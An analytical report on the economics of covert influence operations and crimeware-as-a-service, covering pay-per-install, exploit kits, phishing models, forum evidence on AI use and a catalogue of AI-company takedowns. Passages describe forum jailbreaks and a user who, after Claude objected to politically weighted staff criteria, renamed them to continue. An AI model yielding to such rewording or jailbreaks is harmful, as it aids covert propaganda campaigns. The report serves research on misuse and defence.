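Influencers can cost even more. *Covert political campaigning* (Gaw, Bunquin and colleagues, 2025) studied the 2022 Philippine election through 21 interviews and data on 44,530 influencer accounts. It scored each account on 18 signs of covert campaigning, such as sharing the same links as other accounts at the same time, and identified 1,425 with unusually high scores. Using commercial rate cards, it estimated that hiring these influencers cost $27 million if campaigns paid for every post, or $10.9 million if they paid the busiest and most popular ones a fixed retainer.

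Both totals assume somebody was paying all 1,425, but the scores can't prove this because a devoted volunteer might behave in much the same way. The interviews give firmer evidence about individual prices. One influencer turned down $495 from a politician's team at the start of the election period, $977 three months before the election began, and $4,872 in the last two months. The offers rose almost tenfold, compared with increases of 12% to 15% for messaging accounts. This is one person's account, but the steeper rise is plausible because vendors can add SIM cards when demand rises, whereas few people have a large following and are willing to campaign covertly.

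### Which operators save the most?

Musser's highest estimate is that AI cuts the cost of content by 70%. The effect on an operator's total costs depends on how much of the budget went on content in the first place. If nothing else gets cheaper, the total saving is 70% multiplied by content's share of the budget. The shares in this table are illustrative:

| Content's share of the budget | Fall in total cost | Size of operation the old budget now buys |
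|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 1.08 times as large |
| 30% | 21% | 1.27 times as large |
| 80% | 56% | 2.27 times as large |

The last column assumes that spending on accounts and reach has to grow in step with content. Even if content became free, an operator who spent 30% of the budget on it would save only that 30%.

Few influence operations' budgets are public. Musser used press reports that put the Internet Research Agency's 2014 budget at $10 million, half of it for cash payments that were probably salaries. Not all of the agency's 600 employees wrote posts, so writing content probably accounted for less than half the budget. On those figures, AI would have cut the agency's total costs by less than 35%.

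An operator who already has an audience can save a larger share of the cost of each new campaign. A firm that has paid for its accounts and followers spends little to distribute another message, so most of the extra cost is content. The same is true of a popular channel that wants to publish in another language. Their whole budgets might resemble the first or second row of the table, but their next campaign could resemble the third.

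Operators who only want to drown out a conversation should also benefit, because they need a lot of text and disposable accounts, and both are cheap. They don't need followers if they post under a hashtag that people are already reading.

A percentage saving doesn't measure how much AI helps people who wouldn't have run an operation without it. Some can't write in the target language and can't find or afford anyone who can. Others work alone and would have needed six months to write enough posts. AI removes the main obstacle for these people, provided they already have some way to reach an audience.

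A newcomer with no followers or contacts gains least from cheaper writing, because an advertisement or a placed article costs the same whether a person or a model wrote the text. An operator who relies on hired influencers also saves little, because influencers usually make the content themselves and charge for access to their followers.

### Does AI make distribution cheaper?

The table would understate the savings if AI also lowered the other costs. An operator who spends 30% of the budget on content saves 21% of the budget when only content gets cheaper, but 35% if AI also cuts the other costs by a fifth.

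Market prices show little sign of this so far. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that fake accounts became more expensive between 2024 and 2025 on every platform they compared. They attribute the increase partly to stronger efforts by the platforms. Cheap text could even push account prices up, if operators with more to post want more accounts.

Fake comments are a possible exception, since a person or a machine has to write them. COTSI cites the NATO centre's 2022/2023 edition, which found that €10 bought about 200 comments. In the 2025 advertising test, €121 bought 17,442, or about 1,400 for €10. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, and Instagram received more than three times as many comments as the researchers had ordered, which inflated its total.

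There is better evidence that AI can save labour on running accounts. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built a system in which one model wrote posts, another made pictures of the same invented person, and software posted both through fake accounts on every platform in the experiment. It needed no human help after the initial setup. They also automated account creation on four platforms, although Facebook and Bluesky suspended new accounts immediately. The trial was short and used harmless content, so it doesn't show that such a system could keep a political network running for months. Musser thought the difficulty of keeping large networks undetected would limit scale even if content were cheap.

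Automated replies could reduce the cost of reaching an audience. For the same report, the detection company Cyabra compared fake accounts from 2018 to 2023 with newer ones. The older accounts mostly posted on their own pages and promoted one another. The newer ones more often commented under posts by journalists and influencers, in a suitable tone and language, which gave them access to those people's audiences. Cyabra also analysed 3,622 profiles in the online discussion about Russian drones entering Polish airspace in September 2025, and judged 22% of them to be fake. It didn't establish how many people read the fake profiles' comments or what the operation cost, and because it sells detection, it has an interest in finding sophisticated fakes.

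Operators also use AI for office work. One user asked ChatGPT to edit proposals for Rybar campaigns, the largest of which had a budget of up to $600,000 a year. Another, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, used it to polish status reports on covert operations against dissidents and foreign politicians.

Those status reports suggest that AI had not replaced many of the staff. They described 300 operators in a single province, along with the use of Chinese open-weight models for monitoring, translation and writing. In one update, the user recorded that the unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts had received more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI could not confirm all of the user's claims, but officials reporting to their superiors would have little reason to understate their success.

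## What happened to cybercrime when its tools became a service?

Cybercriminals saw a comparable fall in costs well before generative AI. From the mid-2000s, specialists began selling or renting the tools and infrastructure of computer crime to people who could not have built them. This trade, crimeware-as-a-service, is a useful precedent for the prediction that AI will bring unskilled newcomers into influence operations. Researchers have also measured it directly by infiltrating the services and recording what sellers offered.

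### Pay-per-install and exploit kits

A criminal who wanted to make money from other people's computers once had to write malicious software and then get it onto thousands of machines. Pay-per-install services took over the second job. *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (Caballero, Grier and colleagues, 2011) explains how they worked. A client sent the service a program and a payment. The service paid affiliates to infect computers, for instance by bundling a small "downloader" with harmless software on file-sharing networks. An affiliate earned a commission only after the downloader had fetched the clients' programs, run them and reported back.

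Pay-per-install services charged $100 to $180 to put a client's malware on a thousand computers in the United States or Britain, and $7 to $8 in the regions with least demand, mostly in Asia. Caballero and colleagues wrote programs that imitated the downloaders of four such services, and used them to collect over a million malware files between August 2010 and February 2011. Of the 20 most common malware families at the time, 12 used pay-per-install. The clients included spammers, password thieves, sellers of fake antivirus software and people who faked clicks on advertisements.

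These clients no longer needed to know how to infect a computer. They still had to supply malware that antivirus software would miss, and they disguised it again every 11 days on average, often using tools from another supplier.

It's harder to say who kept the profit. Clients earned whatever they could extract from the infected machines, while the services could sell the same machine several times. When Caballero and colleagues ran one downloader in a controlled environment, it downloaded a collection of other malware within ten minutes. Some affiliates apparently bought infections from one service to resell to another at a higher price. In MIT Technology Review's *Most Malware Tied to Pay-Per-Install Market* (2011), a Berkeley researcher guessed that botnets, networks of infected computers controlled by one person, could be worth millions of dollars a year because they let other criminals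 outsource distribution.

Exploit kits turned the break-in itself into a product. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program. The kit sat on a web server, identified each visitor's browser and tried the exploits that suited it. If one worked, the kit installed the customer's malware. *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) describes how suppliers moved from selling kits to renting them. A licence for the Phoenix kit cost $400 in 2009 and $2,200 by 2012. Blackhole's developer rented out ready-made servers for the rival kit at prices from $50 an hour to $500 a month, and handled hosting, updates and customer support.

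Customers still needed visitors, but they could buy those too. One service that bought web traffic and sold infections paid website owners $0.80 to $3 per thousand visits. Screenshots of Blackhole's control panel suggested that 9% to 14% of visits led to an infection. At those rates, the traffic for a thousand infections cost about $6 to $33, while pay-per-install services had been charging $100 or more for a thousand infections in the richest countries. The comparison is rough, because cheap traffic could come from any country, but it suggests middlemen had a good margin.

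Grier and colleagues studied 77,000 malicious web addresses and found 32 malware families spreading through a handful of exploit kits. Many customers rented one of these kits, Blackhole, which accounted for 29% of the addresses. According to Krebs on Security's *Crimeware Author Funds Exploit Buying Spree* (2013), its author made so much money from rentals that he began buying exploits for a better, more expensive kit, which he shared with far fewer people.

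### Denial of service, phishing and ransomware

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or an internet connection with traffic until it stops working. *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (Collier, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) traces how these attacks went from a protest tactic, in which volunteers used their own computers, to a service called a booter. The customer pays on a website and enters a target, which takes no technical skill. Many customers were online gamers who wanted to disconnect an opponent, so the newcomers were often people who held a grudge or wanted to win a game rather than professional criminals. Running a booter could be very profitable, and *Plug and Prey?* (Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) cites a British police case in which one young operator had made $385,000.

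Phishing kits let people commit fraud without having to program or design anything. A kit contains a copy of a bank's login page and a script that collects whatever victims type into it. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) mentions a phisher who bought his software for $60. Some kits were free, but Cova, Kruegel and Vigna showed in 2008 that many of these contained hidden code that also sent the stolen details to the kit's author.

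Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for unlocking them. In the affiliate version, a developer supplies the malware and the payment system, and affiliates attack the victims. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's 2024 indictment of the alleged developer of LockBit, one of the largest schemes, he usually took 20% of each ransom and left 80% to the affiliate. Prosecutors put his total share at $100 million or more. Affiliates probably kept most of each ransom because they did the hard part, getting into a company's network. They no longer had to write ransomware, but unlike a booter's customers, they still needed the skill to break in or had to buy access from someone who had that skill.

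Zeus, a program for stealing from online bank accounts, is the closest parallel to an open-weight AI model. It appeared in 2007 and originally sold for several thousand dollars a copy, but became free after somebody leaked its source code. Collier and colleagues describe how members of the Zeus community then charged a monthly fee to configure the malware for a particular bank and maintain it. Many customers couldn't use Zeus on their own, so they paid for this labour even though the software was free. An operator who downloads an open-weight model may also need help to set it up, connect it to accounts and keep everything running.

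### Could a newcomer buy every part?

It seems that anyone with some money could use these services to put together a criminal business. Van Wegberg and colleagues tested this by working out which parts eight common types of criminal business needed. They then looked for those parts in data from 2011 to 2017 on eight anonymous online markets, including Silk Road and AlphaBay. These markets mainly sold drugs, but they should also have suited standardised criminal tools, because customer reviews let strangers trade without having to trust each other.

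| What sellers offered | Listings | Estimated sales |
|---|---|---|
| Cashing out, such as stolen card details and money laundering | 12,125 | $7,864,318 |
| Websites, proxies and hacked servers | 664 | $286,405 |
| Email lists and spam services | 550 | $97,280 |
| Malware, mainly ransomware | 310 | $57,598 |
| Botnets | 125 | $46,904 |
| Exploits | 115 | $17,603 |

Cashing out made up about 93% of sales of criminal parts. All the other parts together, including a few smaller categories left out of the table, brought in about $610,000 over six years. The researchers found no listings for three of the parts, including customer support and the code that alters a bank's web page in a victim's browser. Guides and tutorials, however, brought in $2.6 million. Many would-be criminals were apparently buying instructions rather than working tools.

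A few sellers dominated this trade. Just under 10% of them made 80% of the revenue from criminal parts.

Van Wegberg and colleagues compared these modest sales with an FBI estimate that ransomware had earned more than $1 billion in 2016. If newcomers could buy everything they needed to share in that money, sales of the parts should have grown much more than they did. The shortfall suggests that something else was still keeping people out.

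The figures probably understate the trade because the researchers counted customer reviews, and not every buyer leaves one. Anonymous markets are also a poor fit for subscriptions and affiliate schemes, the models Blackhole and LockBit used. Criminal services may therefore have been common elsewhere, but the results still count against the idea that a stranger could buy a complete, ready-made operation. Services let almost anyone order a denial-of-service attack, but running a profitable ransomware business remained much harder.

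### The people who keep the services running

A service shifts work from its customers to the people who run it. Collier and colleagues studied this work through eleven interviews with people who helped run booters, and by reading the forums and chat channels where such people talk. The interviewees spent most of their time on tedious maintenance. They rented and configured servers, moved to new ones when hosting companies banned them, and answered customers who couldn't get the product to work. Forum moderators, who do similar routine work, often earned around $20 a month if they were paid at all.

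Competent server managers were scarce, even though the work was dull. If one quit, a booter could quickly lose its reputation and most of its customers. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a later summary by the same research group, says that services cut the skill customers need to almost nothing, and that people leave these communities far more often because of burnout than because of the justice system.

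Crimeware-as-a-service had many customers with little skill, who depended on a few suppliers and shared infrastructure. This dependence made them vulnerable. Caballero and colleagues pointed out that there were far fewer pay-per-install services than malware families, so closing one service could disrupt many criminals at once, at least until somebody rebuilt it.

News coverage tends to hide how unskilled most customers of cybercrime services are. *A "sophisticated attack"?* (Collier and Clayton, 2022) notes that reports describe almost every cybercrime as sophisticated, even when it is ordinary, because the people involved have incentives to present it that way. For example, a company that has lost its customers' data looks less careless if the thief was highly skilled. Accounts of influence operations may be exaggerated too, since both the firm that sells a campaign and the one that exposes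 it may prefer to make it sound impressive.

### Why easy entry drives returns down

Herley and Florêncio argued that phishing pays badly because it is easy. They compared it to fishing in waters that anyone can enter, where each boat has a reason to catch more and the fish can't breed fast enough to keep up.

Their model describes how the pool of money that phishers can steal, X, changes over time:

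dX/dt = f(X) − m·H(X, E)

Here f(X) is how fast the pool refills, H is the amount phishers take, and E is their total effort. The factor m is at least 1, because a victim who loses a dollar often becomes more careful with the rest. When the pool's size is steady, phishers take f(X)/m. New phishers keep arriving until the average takings per hour, H/E, fall to what they could earn elsewhere.

Suppose phishers make $50 an hour when hardly anyone is phishing, and every thousand hours of weekly effort lowers that rate by $1. If they could earn $20 an hour elsewhere, newcomers will arrive until phishing pays no more than that, which happens at 30,000 hours and $600,000 in total takings a week. A cheap kit then lets in people whose best alternative pays $10 an hour. Weekly effort rises by a third to 40,000 hours, but hourly takings halve to $10, so total takings fall to $400,000.

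Total takings fall in this example only because criminals were already working more than the 25,000 hours a week at which takings peak. In a less crowded trade, cheaper tools would increase total takings at first, although each hour would still earn less.

There was only indirect evidence that phishing had reached this point, because phishers don't publish their earnings. Herley and Florêncio estimated that published figures for phishing losses were up to fifty times too high. They also cited PayPal's security chief, who said in 2007 that phishing was not among the company's five biggest threats. Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job* reports their conclusion that the average phisher made hundreds of dollars a year, not thousands.

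If they were right, a rise in phishing emails may have been a sign that phishers were struggling. People kept taking up phishing because they had heard stories of easy money. The seller of a $60 kit got paid whether or not his customers earned the money back.

### Has generative AI repeated the pattern?

AI could go further than earlier services by turning customers into suppliers. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that someone in Britain had used its model Claude to develop ransomware and was selling it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that this person could not have written or fixed the essential parts, such as the encryption and the code for evading antivirus software, without Claude. Making and selling ransomware is a much bigger step than paying for a booter. This is one case, however, and an AI company can more easily see what a user asks its model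 to write than whether the buyers' attacks succeed.

The best evidence on ordinary cybercriminals comes from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, which has archived more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas searched this archive for discussions of AI and found 97,895 threads that started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. They used software to sort the threads by topic and analysed 3,203 of them closely. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

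Researchers found plenty of interest in AI on cybercrime forums but little sign that it was helping novices. Forum members who could already program said it saved them time. They knew what to ask for and could tell when the code was wrong. Beginners often couldn't, and they had less reason to try, because the forums already offered scripts that others had written and tested. Crimeware-as-a-service had removed much of the skill barrier years earlier, leaving less for AI to remove.

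Sellers promoted products such as WormGPT as chatbots for criminals. These attracted a lot of attention, but most of the discussion was people asking for free access or speculating about what the products might do. The apparent developers of one product eventually admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could get similar results from ChatGPT.

From late 2024, members also complained that jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Some turned to open-weight models, whose makers can't patch copies people have already downloaded. But these models were slower and less capable, and they needed expensive hardware.

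AI made more difference in trades that already relied on mass-produced content. Members used it to fill websites with articles that would attract advertising revenue, to write e-books and to run social media bots and romance scams. Much of this still took hours of editing, and returns were often poor. Website owners blamed falling income on Google's AI summaries and on people asking chatbots instead of searching, and responded by publishing more. Romance scammers said potential victims had become more suspicious or were talking to chatbots instead. This looks a lot like Herley and Florêncio's overfished pool, although here other companies' AI products were also drawing away readers and potential victims.

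Hughes and colleagues later extended their sample to July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads. From January 2026, large numbers of forum members began using Claude for programming, as legitimate programmers were doing. Novices still complained that they couldn't get useful results. Others finished projects with AI's help but couldn't make money from them. Some reported falling prices for software work and fewer freelance jobs. AI gave forum members little advantage over one another because they were all using it.

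Members also talked more about phone farms and residential proxies. Phone farms are collections of real phones that run many accounts at once and get around platforms' device checks. Residential proxies make traffic seem to come from ordinary homes. Cheaper automation seems to have made both more important.

This evidence shows what people on open forums did with AI, not what the models could do. Professional gangs and state hackers are less likely to discuss their methods there, and a novice who succeeded might well keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues argue that real breakthroughs would still have left traces, such as guides or new products for sale, because earlier ones did. This is reasonable for the mass market, but it can't rule out exceptions like the ransomware seller. Up to mid-2026, AI seems to have helped most unskilled people very little, though it helped a few a great deal.

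### How far the comparison holds

Crimeware-as-a-service and generative AI lower the cost of different things. Pay-per-install services sold distribution, so a client with working malware could reach a thousand computers for the price of a good restaurant meal. Generative AI mainly makes content cheaper, and short posts were already cheap. The nearest equivalents to pay-per-install are vendors who sell phone verifications and fake engagement, and they were in business before ChatGPT. They still offer less than pay-per-install did, because a fake account can only put a post where a real person might read it, whereas an infected computer runs the client's program whatever its owner thinks.

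It is also harder for customers to tell whether an influence operation worked than whether a theft did. A thief can count the money he takes. A pay-per-install client can count how many infected computers connect to his server, so he'll soon notice if a supplier is cheating him. Someone who pays for influence sees views and likes, which the supplier may have bought, and even genuine ones don't show that anybody changed their mind. Bad suppliers and useless methods should therefore last longer in influence operations than in theft. Influence clients have unusually poor information, and Herley and Florêncio list poor information among the reasons people stay in a trade that loses money.

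Operators who run political pages for advertising revenue, like the entrepreneurs in Veles, are the exception. They know what each story earns, and they compete for a limited supply of clicks. Judging by the history of phishing, cheap content will probably bring more pages, more operators and less money for each operator.

Cybercrime is a poor guide to government influence operations, which don't need to make a profit. OpenAI found status reports from a Chinese unit whose posts rarely drew much response. A business with those results might have closed, but a government department can continue as long as its superiors approve the budget. As with phishing emails, a large number of posts is therefore poor evidence of success.

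Every ransomware developer is committing a crime, but much of what an influence operation needs is legal, including copywriting, advertising, translation and public relations. Suppliers of these services can advertise openly, sign contracts and hire staff. Pay-per-install shows how much that can matter. It also had a commercial version, in which developers paid $0.10 to $1.50 each time their program was installed as part of a bundle with other software. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* estimates that these networks drove over 60 million download attempts a week, nearly three times as many as malware did. If influence operations follow the same course, much of the growth could come from ordinary-looking marketing firms, and researchers who only watch criminal forums would miss it.

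The division between customers and suppliers should carry over to influence operations despite these differences, because it doesn't depend on why the customer is paying. Newcomers will probably rent accounts and expertise rather than develop their own, and somebody will still have to replace banned accounts and keep the servers running. The person who ordered a campaign may then be less skilled than the campaign suggests.

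Shared suppliers also make it harder to tell who is responsible. Caballero and colleagues warned malware analysts not to confuse the program that infects a computer with the programs it then installs, because the two could belong to different people. Investigators of influence operations face the same problem. If the same accounts promote two different causes, one operator may be behind both, or two clients may have used the same supplier.

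## Which operators appear in the published takedowns?

AI companies can sometimes see who is behind an operation when its posts don't show it, because people use chatbots to plan campaigns, draft sales pitches and write to their managers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that a social media company usually finds an operation once its posts are circulating, whereas an AI company may catch it while the operator is still building it. The AI company then needs outside evidence to learn what happened to the content.

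Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI reported more than 40 networks, including hackers and scammers (*Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2025). Its first report on influence operations, in May 2024, covered several types of operator. According to Michigan Public (2024), they included Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that imitates real news websites; Spamouflage, a huge Chinese network that Meta had linked to law enforcement; and an Israeli marketing firm.

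The table below sorts such cases by operator, based on the findings of the AI company or of investigators it relied on. An operator counts as a state body if the company or investigators linked the accounts to a government, its officials or a state institution, and as a state contractor if they linked the accounts to a private firm working for a government. Commercial operators sold influence to clients other than governments, or to clients nobody could identify. "Other" covers political movements, partisan media networks and individuals who seem to have acted alone. An operator is listed as "unknown" if the only evidence is its own unconfirmed claim about itself or a finding that the accounts probably originated in a particular country. The country listed is the one the operator was based in or took direction from, not the one it targeted.

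| Published | Operation | Country | Operator | Main uses of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Doppelganger | Russia | State contractor | Comments |
| May 2024 | Spamouflage | China | State body | Comments |
| May 2024 | Marketing firm | Israel | Commercial | Articles, comments |
| Aug 2024 | STORM-2035 | Iran | Unknown | Articles, comments |
| Oct 2024 | Stop News | Russia | Commercial | Articles, images |
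| Oct 2024 | A2Z | Not given | Commercial | Comments |
| Oct 2024 | Election network | Rwanda | Unknown | Comments |
| Mar 2025 | Influence-for-hire network | Not given | Commercial | Directing fake accounts |
| June 2025 | Sneer Review | China | Unknown | Comments, performance review |
| June 2025 | High Five | Philippines | Commercial | Comments, sales pitches |
| June 2025 | VAGue Focus | China | Unknown | Posts, messages to possible sources |
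| June 2025 | Helgoland Bite | Russia | Unknown | Posts and articles in German |
| June 2025 | Uncle Spam | China | Unknown | Comments, profile pictures |
| June 2025 | STORM-2035 | Iran | Unknown | Comments |
| Oct 2025 | Stop News | Russia | Commercial | Articles, video scripts |
| Oct 2025 | Nine—emdash Line | China | Unknown | Posts, advice on gaining followers |
| Feb 2026 | Trolling Stone | Pakistan and others | Commercial | Articles, comments |
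| Feb 2026 | No Bell | Russia | Unknown | Long articles, posts |
| Feb 2026 | Fish Food (Rybar) | Russia | Other | Posts, translation, proposals |
| Feb 2026 | "Cyber special operations" | China | State body | Status reports |
| June 2026 | Data Center Bandwagon | China | State contractor | Comments, images, code |
| June 2026 | Tech and Tariffs | China | Unknown | Comments, cartoons |
| Aug 2026 | International Burke Institute | Russia | Unknown | Promotional posts |
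| Sept 2026 | Central African radio station | Russia | State body | Scripts, contracts, staff ratings |
| Sept 2026 | State media desks | Russia | State body | News writing and translation |
| Sept 2026 | Three propaganda institutions | Iran | State body | Plans, manuals, posts |
| Sept 2026 | Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | UAE | State body | Briefings, reports, testimony |
| Sept 2026 | LKM Company | France | Commercial | Articles for fake news sites |
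| Sept 2026 | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri | Turkey | Commercial | Software to run fake accounts |
| Sept 2026 | Pro-Awami League network | Bangladesh | Other | Automated fake news |
| Sept 2026 | Mojahedin network | Iranian exiles | Other | Impersonation, profiling, posts |
| Sept 2026 | Pro-government posts | Kenya | Unknown | Posts in batches of 50 |
| Oct 2026 | Dark Clark | Russia | Unknown | Internal reports, fake documents |
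| Oct 2026 | Bogus Bylines | Iran | Unknown | Articles, comments, internal reports |

Anthropic published the cases from March 2025 and September 2026, and OpenAI published the rest. The totals for 2024 and 2025 are minimums because they leave out some reports, including OpenAI's from February 2025.

| Operator | 2024 (at least) | 2025 (at least) | 2026 (to October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State body | 1 | 0 | 5 |
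| State contractor | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Commercial | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Unknown | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 7 | 9 | 18 |

Russia, China and Iran account for 22 of the 34 cases, but their governments may not have run all 22. The evidence ties only eight of the 34 cases to a state body or contractor, including one in the United Arab Emirates. Unknown operators in Russia, China or Iran ran another twelve. The number of state-run cases could therefore be from eight to twenty, or higher if some of the commercial operators' unidentified clients were governments.

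The apparent rise in state bodies in 2026 is due in large part to which companies were reporting. Half of that year's cases came from a single Anthropic report, while OpenAI's annual total rose only from eight to nine. OpenAI also left the operator unknown in 13 of its 24 cases, compared with one of Anthropic's ten, either because it is more cautious about naming operators or because it has less evidence.

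Some operators appear twice. OpenAI's earlier *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes the return of STORM-2035, which the company had banned in August 2024. Stop News also returned, and OpenAI linked the influence-for-hire network in Anthropic's first report to the operator behind A2Z. With these three repeats, the 34 cases involve at most 31 operators. Spamouflage and the "cyber special operations" may also share an operator, because OpenAI's investigations of both led to the same website attacking Chinese dissidents.

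### China's police units and their contractors

The most detailed information about a state's staffing in any takedown comes from the status reports of the user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. Besides the 300 operators in one province, the reports mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere, which suggests at least several hundred people nationally. The user claimed that thousands of accounts, many of them fake, had made millions of posts on Chinese networks and tens of thousands on foreign ones.

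Much of the work they described wasn't writing, so cheaper text saves little on it. Operators reportedly provoked one dissident into arguments and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies to get his X account restricted. Plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed them and circulated the pictures as if they were authentic. Operators supposedly once posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that he or she had broken the law.

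The units used AI mostly where OpenAI could not see it. One monthly report mentioned experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. The units ran these models on their own machines. After ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's future prime minister, the units apparently went ahead without it.

OpenAI could check parts of this account. It found social media posts using a hashtag from the campaign against the Japanese politician. The user also described spreading a false death notice for the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such a campaign in 2023. But OpenAI had no independent evidence of the number of staff, which somebody reporting to a superior might exaggerate.

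If the same 300 people made the 50,000 posts that the user counted on Western platforms, they averaged about 170 each, roughly one shift's quota at the Internet Research Agency. The period the posts cover is unknown, and the staff posted far more on Chinese networks, but writing for foreigners was probably a small part of their job.

Other Chinese operations seem to have involved similar office routines. In the Sneer Review operation, an apparent performance review listed timelines and account maintenance tasks, starting with logging in to each account to check that it still worked. One user claimed to work for China's Propaganda Department, but OpenAI couldn't confirm it.

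Provincial governments also appear to buy this work from private companies. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who probably belonged to a social media team at a Chinese technology firm with provincial clients. They used ChatGPT to produce comments and comic strips blaming data centres for high electricity bills, and accounts posing as Americans posted these on X. They also asked for code to automate logins. One of their work reports explained how to keep Facebook accounts active by giving them believable everyday lives and preparing backups. Users in a second cluster wrote like members of the public security system and called their accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters, but OpenAI couldn't identify their employer. Both groups used ChatGPT even though Chinese models were available, and OpenAI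 didn't know why.

Documents leaked in 2025 from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describe a more automated system. It was meant to follow public debate, build profiles of individuals and use AI to write posts suited to them. GoLaxy disputed researchers' conclusions about the documents. The documents are better evidence of what the company wanted to build than of how many people it needed to run the system.

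### Russia's staff, contractors and borrowed writers

A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to help manage staff and to write material for the station Radio Lengo Songo. The Wagner Group, Prigozhin's mercenary company, had created the station in 2017. Anthropic linked the user to a Wagner influence branch that Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have taken over in late 2023. The Company, the network whose leaked files listed prices for placed articles, has a similar history.

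The user had Claude draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Claude also wrote job descriptions, a three-strike dismissal process and criteria for scoring articles. The user then scored the staff's work and asked which employees to keep. When Claude objected to the political weighting, the user gave the criteria neutral names and continued.

Anthropic also banned four accounts that supplied content to Russian state media. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova turned local news into Russian-language articles. A contractor wrote Spanish articles for Sputnik and for a supposedly independent Telegram channel, and an employee of another state outlet wrote captions and scripts for live broadcasts. Some of this was open propaganda, but the covert part was passing claims through a chain of outlets so that they appeared independently confirmed.

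The Social Design Agency, the contractor whose advertising CheckFirst studied, ran Doppelganger. The leaked files describe a firm that had people writing articles, drawing cartoons and posting comments on themes agreed with Russian officials. OpenAI found that Doppelganger used its tools to write comments, so this was an existing business trying out AI rather than a new one that AI made possible.

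Two of the latest Russian cases relied on other sources of cheap content. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers Dark Clark, which ran a research centre in Latin America. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) reports that the centre recruited local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. These recruits seem to have produced much of the centre's published research. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents. They also used it to update their bosses, Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*.

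The other case was the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as an Israel-based community of experts. Constantinescu (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation* that the operation used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the institute. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere online, which is even cheaper than generating text. It isn't clear who was in charge. OpenAI traced the accounts to Russia but didn't establish that everyone connected with the institute knew about the operation, according to Ynetnews' *OpenAI exposes Russian influence campaign built around Israel-based think tank*.

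### Iran and the United Arab Emirates

The three Iranian institutions used AI mainly for planning and administration. One belongs to the culture ministry, another ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad, and the third is a cultural observatory. Their staff had Claude write operating manuals, lists of targets and a nine-part plan for influence abroad. The Mashhad group already had dozens of activists, who repackaged material from the security services under invented identities. It also paid to promote posts on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms.

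Bogus Bylines, the Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October 2026, focused on getting articles published. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that it produced nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented Western journalists.

Anthropic attributed another operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates, though only one person seems to have used the account. That person gave Claude a file of standing instructions for a campaign to "dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally", and reused it across hundreds of sessions. The campaign had about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. The same person profiled 18 members of the European Parliament and compiled files on UN investigators who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan.

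The same operator wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither should mention the Emirates. Anthropic's account is inconsistent about whether the testimony was delivered. In its summary of trends, Anthropic refers to testimony delivered at a live session, but in its description of the case, it says it couldn't confirm that any of the testimony reached its audience.

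### The other operators in Anthropic's report

Anthropic traced two of its remaining cases to companies that sold influence. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, ran about 70 fake news sites and published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. It sometimes rewrote the same story to suit opposing political sides. The Turkish firm BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri used Claude to build a platform for targeting voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies, with about 1,000 fake X accounts. It sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no sign that it got one. Such a contract would have made the firm a state contractor under the coding rule.

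Iranian exiles ran another operation. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization, an opposition movement, and found that at least four of its users worked for the movement's official media. The operators gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an activist so that it could imitate him, then used Claude to talk to his contacts inside Iran. People still supervised the work closely. Correctors passed content to managers, and a committee had to approve it.

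The Bangladeshi network was much smaller. One person used 29 Claude accounts and a program called "fake_news_3.py" to produce false stories supporting the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. Anthropic found no evidence that the party paid for or directed it. The Kenyan user posted praise for the government and used the same method to advertise shops, which suggests a marketing business. Anthropic didn't know who the user was, so the case remains "unknown".

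### Did AI replace the staff?

Most of these organisations seem to have added AI to their existing staff. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI said the users it banned repeatedly fitted AI into their existing ways of working rather than designing new ones around it. The later cases mostly match that description. The Central African station kept its journalists, the Mashhad group kept its activists, and Dark Clark recruited researchers.

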